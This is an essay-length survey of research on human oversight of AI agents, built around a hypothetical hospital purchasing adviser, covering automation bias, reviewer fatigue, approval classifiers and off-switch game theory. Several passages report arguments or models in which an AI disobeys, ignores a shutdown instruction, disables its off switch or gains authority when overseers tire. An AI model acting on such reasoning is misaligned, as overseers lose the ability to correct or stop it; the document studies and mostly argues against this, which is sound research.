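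But users may reject plans more often because a plan contains more to object to. Suppose a user objects to any single step 3% of the time, and rejects a plan if she objects to any step in it. She would reject a plan of n steps with probability 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which reaches 39% at about 16 steps. So a user could produce both of Anthropic's figures while looking no harder at each step of a 16-step plan than at a single prompt. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a small change, whereas refusing a command usually means something looks wrong.

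Nobody has planted bad plans to see how many people stop them, so the 39%, like any refusal rate, doesn't show whether people reject the bad plans. It does show that people still say no. And a user who rejects a plan does it before the agent has started work, when changing course is easiest.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

Software testers with no stake in the outcome might be unusually careless. Doctors have stronger reasons to check the advice they get. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got recommendations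 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the other half got unaltered recommendations. Three reviewers scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in.

Despite their training, physicians given partly wrong advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 points. Only half of the cases came with wrong advice, so if the errors did no harm elsewhere, they lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT voluntarily, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial was small and the patients were fictitious. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether these physicians would have done better alone.

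Experience helps reviewers somewhat in catching wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A person whose adviser has a good record is in much the same position as the radiologists were after the first ten mammograms.

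Hospitals have also long used software that alerts clinicians to problems with their prescriptions, and clinicians can often override the alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) covers one specialist hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped the prescription 96.9% of the time, warnings 54.2% and reminders 0.99%. The first figure probably reflects the software more than the clinicians, since a mandatory alert leaves them little choice. The hospital issued more than 52,000 reminders, 42% of its roughly 124,000 alerts, and they led to 517 changed prescriptions.

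A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians have stopped thinking, though, because the alert may not matter for the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a more targeted warning, which appears when a patient's genes suggest that the body will break down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency medicine and 57% in rheumatology. It was 60% for patients who had taken this kind of painkiller before and 4% for those who hadn't. Clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could go on taking it, or they may have renewed old prescriptions out of habit. Either way, their responses varied with the patient's history, which is relevant to the decision. A designer should check whether a principal's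 approvals also vary with relevant facts.

### Borrowed answers and confidence

If a designer asks the manager whether she thought about an order before approving it, her answer may not be reliable. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They found that people who had an AI to consult became more confident, even though the AI was often wrong.

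In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong and a correct one that takes some thought. A third of them worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to randomly give the correct answer on some puzzles and the obvious wrong one on others. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

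People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Their average confidence was 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone, and it wasn't significantly lower among those who had seen more wrong answers.

The 79.8% figure somewhat overstates surrender, because some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. Its wrong answers were the tempting ones, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Surrender can also be a sensible policy, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. On their figures, people with the chatbot would do better than people working alone if it was right more than about 36% of the time. The hospital's adviser is right 95% of the time, so a manager who surrenders to it will make good purchases on the whole, though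 she won't have decided on them herself.

In a second experiment with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some of them only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit made people less accurate, with or without the chatbot, but those who consulted it followed wrong advice about as often as people without the limit (72.3% compared with 74.6%). In a third experiment, they paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy. A designer therefore shouldn't expect more time or higher stakes to be enough to make a principal check the advice.

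### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

The evidence so far concerns single sessions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument and argue that the damage builds up across sessions, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who supervises an AI agent has to pursue her own goal while judging the agent's steps, and the agent produces more than she can read. As she tires, she approves more. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice at it and becomes worse at spotting the agent's mistakes.

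They then describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge had no reason to consider. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions and judge the systems by how often users approve. A tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly. A system trained on her approvals may learn, without anyone intending it, to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which weaken her scrutiny further.

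Good experiments support this argument's claims about fatigue and automation bias. The claim that people lose their skills over months of using AI agents has weaker evidence, including developers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call it only a potential one.

They answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

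A better reply is that people do tire, but the problem is how systems ask for approval, not oversight itself. The strongest evidence for this comes from a second randomised trial by the Pakistani team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). In it, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw simple cues about where to look: ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy score and coloured traffic light for each case. These physicians still made every diagnosis themselves, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

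The reply has two weaknesses. Six cases can't show what happens after six months, when a traffic light may be as easy to ignore as a reminder about a prescription. The researchers also produced the lights by averaging three other AI models' ratings, and the overall score doesn't distinguish physicians who may have thought harder when they saw red from those who may have just followed the light.

In practice the disagreement is narrow, since Mitchell and colleagues also want better design. They suggest that overseers record their own view before they see the agent's, take enforced breaks, and regularly do the work without AI. They also list signs that a person's review is weakening: she spends less time on each approval while her approval rate stays the same, spends no more time on complicated matters than on simple ones, disagrees less often over the weeks, or no longer asks for more information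 when the stakes rise.

A hospital could collect all of these from the adviser's log, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and a measure tends to stop working once people know they are judged by it. For example, a manager who hears that fast approvals look bad can make her reviews seem longer by leaving the window open while she does something else.

### Handing the approvals to a second machine

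Anthropic responded to tired reviewers by asking for their approval less often. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have run by default in "auto mode", where a classifier checks the agent's commands in place of the user. The classifier is an AI model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. When it blocks a command, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the manual prompts return. Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped far more of the planted commands than the testers did. Even if it is a much better guard, its use raises the question of who now decides whether a command runs.

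For single commands, a second machine can do the reviewing. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes its classifier as "a substitute for a human approver". When the company examined the dangerous actions that the classifier had let through, it found that in most cases the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier was guessing what the user would allow, much as the hospital's adviser guesses what the manager would choose.

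Some features of the design give the user more control. The classifier doesn't see the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. Users can also edit the rules about what to trust and what to block, so that the classifier applies their decisions instead of Anthropic's defaults.

A classifier can therefore save a person time, but she gains authority over decisions only if she spends that time on the choices that depend on what she wants. In the hypothetical hospital, a second system could catch a recalled fluid or an order for ten times too many gloves, and the manager would lose nothing by leaving such checks to it. But it couldn't settle whether the hospital should depend on one firm for all its pumps. If she spends the time she saves on other work instead of that question, the two systems run the purchasing between them.

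Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment suggests that this advice will work only if people aren't asked fifty trivial questions before the important one.

### What European law asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse those outputs. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch and no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee in an hour.

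Passi and Singh (2026) conclude in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, that a person who oversees an AI agent needs to know what it can do, see what it is doing, have control over it, and intervene before a small error becomes serious. A developer can build in explanations, displays and a stop button, but the person also needs time to use them, which depends mostly on the organisation that deploys the system. Passi and Singh argue that builders and deployers should share a responsibility that now falls on the user.

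Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and the administration of justice. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records. It postponed the date for those uses to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, the new date is 2 August 2028.

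Even then, many advisers will fall outside the rule. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Annex III doesn't list the buying of hospital supplies. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems built to work largely on their own.

### Estimating one person's capacity

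If the law sets no standard, the invented hospital has to find out for itself what its manager can review. Suppose it collects past orders that a colleague has already judged with plenty of time, and asks her to review some at ten seconds each, some at one minute and some at four minutes. She recognises 5% of the mismatches at ten seconds, 50% at one minute and 90% at four. If the orders come to her at random, she can expect these results from her 40 minutes a day:

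| Time per order | Orders reviewed | Mismatches among them | Mismatches caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 240 | 12 | 0.6 |
| 1 minute | 40 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 minutes | 10 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

She should take the test at the hour when she normally signs orders, after she has signed her usual number, because testing her fresh would overstate how well she reviews. The test can't show whether she would notice that an order is missing, because it only includes orders she is given to review.

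At every speed, the reviewer misses at least 11 of the day's 12 mismatches. Reviewing a few orders carefully does slightly worse than skimming them all, because she rarely comes across a mismatch. If someone could pick out ten orders that contained five of the twelve, spending four minutes on each would catch 4.5 mismatches a day, ten times as many as spending the same time on each of ten orders chosen at random.

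## Choosing whether to act, ask or hold

To find the ten orders that most need the manager's attention, the adviser has to decide for each of the 240 orders whether to act, ask her or leave it alone. If it asks, it also has to decide whether to hold until she answers.

### Thresholds for acting and asking

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, gave a simple rule for this choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

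The rule needs four utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for the user. The program either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the action or doesn't. If p is the probability that the user wants it, the expected utilities are

acting: p·u(act, wanted) + (1 − p)·u(act, unwanted)

not acting: p·u(don't act, wanted) + (1 − p)·u(don't act, unwanted).

Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants it, which is u(act, wanted) − u(don't act, wanted). Let L be the loss from acting when the user doesn't, which is u(don't act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Acting is better when p·B is larger than (1 − p)·L, so the program should act when p is above

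p* = L / (L + B).

If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is 90%.

Asking has one utility if the user wants the action and another if they don't. It is usually a little worse than doing what the user wants, because it interrupts, but much better than doing something the user doesn't want. Including it as an option replaces the single threshold with two. Suppose the hospital's adviser has to guess whether the manager wants another box of a dressing that one ward is trying out. Ordering it is worth 1 if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't. Leaving it is worth 0.4 if she wants it, because she then has to order it herself, and 1 if she doesn't. Asking is worth 0.9 either way, because the interruption takes away 0.1. If p is the probability that she wants the box, ordering is worth p on average and leaving it is worth 1 − 0.6p. The adviser should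 therefore do nothing when p is below about 17%, order the box when p is above 90%, and ask when p is in between.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the manager is on the phone to a ward and the loss from interrupting her is 0.3, the adviser should ask only when p is between 50% and 70%. If the loss is more than 0.375, asking is never the best choice, and the adviser should order whenever p is above 62.5%. An adviser following this rule therefore makes more decisions without consulting her as she gets busier, even though it considers only her interests.

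Waiting for a better moment can avoid this. Horvitz measured how long people spent reading a message before they opened the calendar. Longer messages took more time, so he had LookOut wait longer before making its offer. An adviser with an order due next week can wait until the manager is off the phone.

LookOut's users could set the utilities, or just the two thresholds. This control may matter more than the formula, because whoever chooses the numbers decides how often the user has a say. A manager who can't assign a utility to an unwanted box of dressings can still tell the adviser to ask unless it is 95% sure. This protects her only if the adviser is right about 95% of the time when it reports being 95% sure.

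When a user ignored LookOut's question, the program held off on scheduling anything, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. An adviser that asks and then goes ahead if it hears nothing gives the person it advises much less say.

### The off-switch game

In Horvitz's approach, the designer has to supply a utility for asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead calculates it from how the person would respond to the question. The paper examines when a robot would have a reason to let a human switch it off.

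In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot can only assign probabilities to its possible values. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to benefit her, so they share the same payoff.

Without asking, the robot can get E[U] on average by acting or 0 by switching itself off, so its best result is max(E[U], 0). If it waits and she judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The average result is then E[max(U, 0)], and the gain from asking is

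Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

Suppose the hospital's adviser is considering a cheaper wound dressing, worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Ordering it has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so an adviser that checked only whether the expected value was positive would place the order. If the manager judges correctly, she will approve a good dressing and reject a bad one, so asking her has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The adviser should then ask unless the question and the delay would reduce that value by more than 6.

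Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assign no penalty to asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns one penalty to asking and another to the human's review. Suppose these are 1 and 2 for the dressing. A question is worth 7 − 1 − 2 = 4 if the manager reviews it properly, but if she answers by trusting the adviser, it is worth 1 − 1 = 0, which is worse than not asking.

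The gain from asking also shrinks as the adviser becomes more confident. If it puts the probability of a good result at 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and asking 9.9, so even a small delay outweighs the gain of 0.2. But if the true probability is 0.7, an overconfident adviser that acts without asking gives up a gain of 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct", while an underconfident one will be ineffective.

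They also point out that the robot in their game can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that a robot with other sources of information may do better to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. An adviser that can read the manager's email could similarly predict her answer instead of asking for it.

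### A principal who approves everything

The gain of 6 depends on the manager judging correctly. Suppose she approves 97% of requests whatever they contain. Asking about the dressing is then worth 0.97 × 1 = 0.97, which is less than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, in general, waiting is never better than the best the robot could do alone if the person's answer is unrelated to U.

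Most reviewers are somewhere between these extremes. Let c again be the share of bad proposals the manager refuses, and f the share of good ones. Asking is then worth

7(1 − f) − 6(1 − c),

so it gains 6c − 7f compared with acting. With the rough rates from Anthropic's planted commands (c falling from 17% to 5%, and f around 3%), asking about the dressing would gain 0.81 early in a session and 0.09 after fifty prompts. The same question could be worth nine times as much at the start of the day.

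Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The testers who approved dangerous commands don't fit that description well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern of human error, and the robot's choice then depends on five statistics.

The adviser shouldn't stop asking the manager just because 0.97 is less than 1, even if her approvals are no better than chance. Her case is different from those in which a machine sometimes shouldn't offer the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't show the child a big red off switch.

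A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that she isn't reading, since a perfect reviewer would approve 95%. Even a slight chance that she is reading is enough to make asking worthwhile. If she judges correctly with probability q and otherwise approves 97% of requests blindly, asking is worth 7q + 0.97(1 − q). Before subtracting anything for the burden of asking, this exceeds 1 once q passes half a percent.

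The adviser may also have caused the poor review. A toddler can't judge a car's driving however the car asks, but the manager could have judged the dressing if the adviser had asked her first thing in the morning instead of after two hundred other questions. If an adviser could act alone whenever its principal stopped paying attention, it would gain authority by adding trivial questions. Poor review is a reason to ask fewer questions, ask them earlier, or ask someone with more time.

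Finally, the manager is accountable for the purchases, which gives her a right to decide that doesn't depend only on her accuracy. The game leaves this out and includes only the payoff U, so in the game whoever judges U better should decide. If the manager can't review some class of orders, the adviser should report that to the hospital instead of taking them over.

### The case for disobedience

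*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes the opposing case. In its model, a person gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot chooses whether to follow it. The person knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot can gradually infer what she wants from her orders.

A robot that always obeys a person repeats all her mistakes. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of her can do at least as well as an obedient one by acting on its best estimate of her preferences, and does better if she isn't perfectly rational. They call the extra value the autonomy advantage, and a robot can have it only if it sometimes disobeys. The more mistakes she makes, the larger the advantage eventually becomes, although her mistakes also slow the robot's learning. Their example is a self-driving car, which should defer to an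 owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow but shouldn't let a child turn on manual driving by accident.

Suppose the manager orders small gloves for a ward eleven months in a row and extra-large ones in the twelfth. She has probably clicked the wrong line, and the robot in Milli's model would send small ones. That robot can only obey or disobey, but an adviser can ask whether she meant it. Asking takes a few seconds of her time and gains most of the autonomy advantage. The theorem therefore supports questioning strange orders more than overriding them.

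Another argument for acting alone starts from what the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, change the original game so that the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and her AI assistant doesn't. The assistant knows which version its code was written for, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely:

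| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by refusing on the old version and agreeing on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So the assistant does better by sometimes not deferring, even when its goals match the user's exactly and she is perfectly rational.

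The assistant could do better still by telling her which code it has. She would then run the code in the two good cases and refuse it in the two bad ones, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions with no loss. An adviser that knows something its principal doesn't should therefore tell her, if she has time to listen. But she may have time for only part of it, and Garber and colleagues found that adding a limited channel of communication can make the best strategy less deferential.

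They also prove that an AI which knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her. An adviser would be unwise to apply this result to itself, because it would first have to establish that the manager knows nothing missing from its records. For example, she may have heard that morning that the nurses can't open the new catheter's packaging with gloves on, and nobody has written it down.

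### When the adviser's model is wrong

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did less damage. The robot then obeyed more often than it would have with the true model, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

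An adviser might compare catheters only by price, delivery time and fault rate. If the manager keeps ordering a more expensive catheter because of its packaging, the adviser will treat her orders as mistakes. It will then become more confident that it knows better, even though she is considering something it has left out.

Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period, ten orders long in their simulation, in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model of the person's preferences can explain them. If many of the orders would be wrong under every set of preferences the model allows, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime. Their simulated people chose among ten actions and had preferences that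 were a weighted sum of ten features, a much simpler setting than a hospital.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) takes the worry about wrong models further. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, an AI learns a person's goals by working with her. The paper argues that an AI that defers because it is uncertain about her goals will stop deferring if its programmers misdescribed what it is uncertain about.

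In Carey's example, the AI has a 10% chance of having a sign error that makes it count a serious loss as a gain. In half of those cases, the error leads it to a result in which the human loses 50, and it ignores her instruction to shut down because it calculates that carrying on is better. This happens 5% of the time, an average loss of 2.5, while she can never gain more than 2. Carey then adds a hard-coded rule that the AI shuts down when told to. The rule doesn't fix the error, but she can now get 0.9 on average. The rule stops working if the AI can reach its goal by a route that avoids the shutdown button.

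*Human Control* (2023) similarly describes how such systems may ignore instructions if the person is less rational or if the systems start from inaccurate beliefs about what she wants. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to avoid this weakness by giving the AI a small set of separate utilities and proving that they keep the AI open to correction in a version of Garber's game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) calls this approach lexicographic, meaning the utilities are strictly ranked and no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. Unlike the original game, Nayebi's approach doesn't require the AI to be uncertain about what people want.

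Carey's argument is about shutdown, but it also applies to holds. If the adviser holds an order only when its own calculation favours asking, an error in the calculation also removes the hold. The hospital can avoid this with a purchasing system that blocks any order above $50,000 until the manager signs it, whatever the adviser calculates. The limit should cover the total spent with a supplier, or six orders of $9,000 would get round it.

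### Models that pass cases to a person

All these rules require an estimate of how well the principal judges. Learning to defer is a method in which developers train a model on data about its own errors and those of a human expert. The model then either answers a case itself or passes it to the expert.

Older systems passed the cases they were unsure about to an expert, at a fixed penalty for each. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued that a model should also consider how good the expert is at that kind of case. If a model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment but the doctor is even worse, the patient is better off with the model's answer.

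Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method its standard mathematical form. An ideal model passes a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model is. For example, if the model has an 80% chance of being right and a doctor is right about such cases 85% of the time, the model passes the case to the doctor.

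Most versions treat the 85% as fixed, but people's accuracy changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a model that learns how an expert's accuracy varies over time and passes the expert fewer cases when that accuracy drops. With a simulated radiologist reading chest X-rays over a working week, the model scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 for the standard method. They exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a real clinic could be smaller.

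Passing cases to an expert can tire them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert who improves during a short warm-up and then gets worse with each case the system sends. The system therefore plans over the whole session, saving the expert for cases where a person helps most. It beat standard methods in simulations, but the simulations did not include any recovery during breaks.

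Both methods make better use of a tired expert, but they do it by taking decisions away from her. Mou and colleagues warn that this can reduce human oversight if the model is wrong, and say that experts should remain able to override it. They also note that a system that rarely passes cases to the expert can't detect when she has recovered. A purchasing manager whose decisions are taken over on a hectic Monday could find that the system is still making them on Tuesday. Zhang and colleagues' system lets the designer set both a minimum and a maximum share of cases for the person, and the minimum would limit how many decisions she loses.

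The method doesn't work for some decisions because developers need a correct answer to each training case. They can establish whether an X-ray shows a fracture, but they have no correct answer for whether the hospital should depend on one firm for all its pumps. Developers could use the manager's past decisions as the answers, but then it would count as an error whenever she changed her mind.

### Taking back control after a mistake

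An adviser's mistakes may also come in runs. If it records the wrong pack size for one order, the stock count will be wrong, and so will next week's order. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model a project that a human and an AI take turns in running. In simplified form, with one kind of incident, the rate of incidents at time t is

λ(t) = μ + (1 − e)·Σ φ(t − tₖ).

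Here μ is the background rate and the tₖ are the times of past incidents. The function φ gives the extra risk from each past incident, which fades with time, and e, between 0 and 1, is the effort put into checking. Checking makes one incident less likely to lead to another but doesn't remove the background risk. The human can take over or hand back control, and incurs a penalty for her work, her checking and each handover.

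Yan and colleagues first looked for this pattern in records of AI agents at work. Forecasts that used past incidents beat forecasts that didn't, but the main test on coding agents had only 52 incidents in 78 sessions, and the labels were provisional. They then trained a policy in a simulation. In an example run, it became readier to take control after incidents. As time passed without an incident, it checked less and became readier to hand control back. On average, the policy did better than leaving either the AI or the human in charge throughout.

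The results depend heavily on the cost assigned to the human's time. When runs began with the AI in charge, the human was in control 76% of the time if her fixed cost was a quarter below the baseline, and 14% if it was a quarter above. A hospital that slightly overvalued its manager's time could therefore remove her from control almost entirely. The simulation also assumes that checking works and that the human learns of incidents promptly. Handovers happen at random moments, at a rate the policy sets, so the method can't serve as an emergency stop.

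In a simple version of the idea, the hospital could have the adviser ask about related orders for a few weeks after a confirmed mistake, including orders it would normally place alone. The adviser would then return to its usual thresholds if nothing else went wrong. Someone else should decide what counts as a mistake, because an adviser that missed its own error wouldn't know to ask more often.

### Three hospital matters

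For most purchases, the probabilities and utilities will be guesses. A designer can still sort matters by how much could go wrong, whether the hospital could undo it, and whether the answer depends on facts or on what the hospital values. Three invented cases come out differently:

| Matter | Stakes | Can the hospital undo it? | Turns on values? | What the adviser does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine glove order | Low | Yes | No | Acts |
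| Change of drug supplier | High | Only at first | Partly | Asks early and holds |
| Sharing scarce pumps between wards | High | Not for patients who waited | Yes | Presents the facts and holds |

Suppose a correct glove order is worth $100 to the hospital, a wrong one costs $40 to send back, and the adviser is right 97% of the time. Asking the manager first would save an average of $1.20 (3% of $40) but take four minutes of the manager's time. If that time costs $4, the adviser should place the order without asking. Asking would be worth it only if the adviser were right less than 90% of the time. The manager can permit this with a standing rule and check a few of the orders afterwards.

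Changing the supplier of an antibiotic could save $20,000 a year, but if the new labels confuse the wards, the hospital could lose $100,000 and patients could be hurt. At a 90% chance of success, acting is worth 0.9 × $20,000 − 0.1 × $100,000 = $8,000, before subtracting anything for harm to patients. Asking someone who could tell whether the labels were safe would be worth 0.9 × $20,000 = $18,000, because the hospital would switch only if they were. The manager probably can't tell in four minutes, so the adviser should ask early enough for her to consult a pharmacist. Meanwhile it should hold and keep buying from the current supplier. Holding costs about $55 a day in lost savings, or $770 over two weeks, much less than the $10,000 gained by getting a good answer before acting. The adviser should also tell her when the old contract ends, because switching back will be much harder after that.

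Now suppose the hospital has 12 spare infusion pumps, intensive care has asked for 10, and the cancer ward has asked for 6. The adviser can estimate how many treatments each split would delay, and for how long. But it can't calculate U without deciding how much a delayed chemotherapy session matters compared with a greater risk in intensive care. In the off-switch game, U is a fact the human already knows, but here nobody knows it, because nobody has yet decided how to weigh the two wards' patients against each other.

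The adviser should set out the effects of each split, give no recommendation unless someone asks for one, and hold. It should also check who has the authority to decide, since a purchasing manager may not be allowed to choose between patients and the hospital's senior doctors may have to. Holding also affects patients, because the pumps stay where they are in the meantime, which may simply be the ward that asked first. So the adviser needs to tell the person deciding where the pumps are now, which patients are waiting, and how long they can safely wait.

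A decision can also move from one row of the table to another. If a newspaper reports that the glove supplier uses forced labour, the next glove order becomes a question of values, even though the price and quality haven't changed. A rule based only on cost would let the adviser place the order, so the manager's standing rule should require the adviser to ask when something other than price or stock has changed.

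## Grouping questions and choosing their order

Once the adviser has identified which matters need the manager, it has to decide how to present them. Thirty questions asked one by one through the day affect her attention differently from the same thirty in a list at nine o'clock. A single well-chosen rule might make most of them unnecessary.

The adviser can ask each question as soon as it arises, save questions for a scheduled batch, or ask the person it advises to approve a plan and then carry out the steps without asking about each one. She can also write standing rules. A rule covers far more decisions per minute of her attention than a single question does, but she knows much less about each decision when she writes the rule.

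### Interruptions and delays

A question asked as soon as it arises puts strain on a person as well as taking her time. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke found that people finished interrupted tasks faster than uninterrupted ones, and equally well. They made up for the interruptions by working faster, but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. A hospital that looked only at the quality of its manager's other work might therefore not notice the strain that interruptions put on her.

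Batches seem to help somewhat. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* describes a randomised experiment with 237 people, in which those who received their notifications in three daily batches felt more attentive, more productive and less stressed than those who received them as usual.

A Dutch financial services company tried something similar with email. For a month, it encouraged four teams to check email at most three times a day, while three other teams carried on as before (Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger, 2022, *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?*). People in the batching teams reported fewer interruptions and, just after the month ended, less emotional exhaustion. The benefit was larger for people who received a lot of email and for those who thought nobody expected an instant reply. The benefit had disappeared two weeks later,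 perhaps because people were by then free to return to their old habits. The company assigned teams by location, not at random, and only 53 of the 112 workers completed the survey at the end of the month. Earlier results are also mixed. In one laboratory experiment that Wijngaards and colleagues cite, batching relieved stress in emotionally stable people but increased it in people prone to anxiety.

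These studies measured how people felt, not whether they made better decisions. They suggest that batches work best when nobody is waiting impatiently for a reply. An AI adviser can wait for a reply more easily than a colleague can, though its suppliers still have deadlines.

The harm from a delay depends on what information the adviser is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 84 tasks from an existing collection. Each task's instructions lacked a piece of information, which the agents received at different points in the work. The clearest results come from short tasks of 6 to 20 actions. The table shows the share of these tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts when they lacked either the goal (what to produce) or an input (which data to use).

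| When the agent learned it | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

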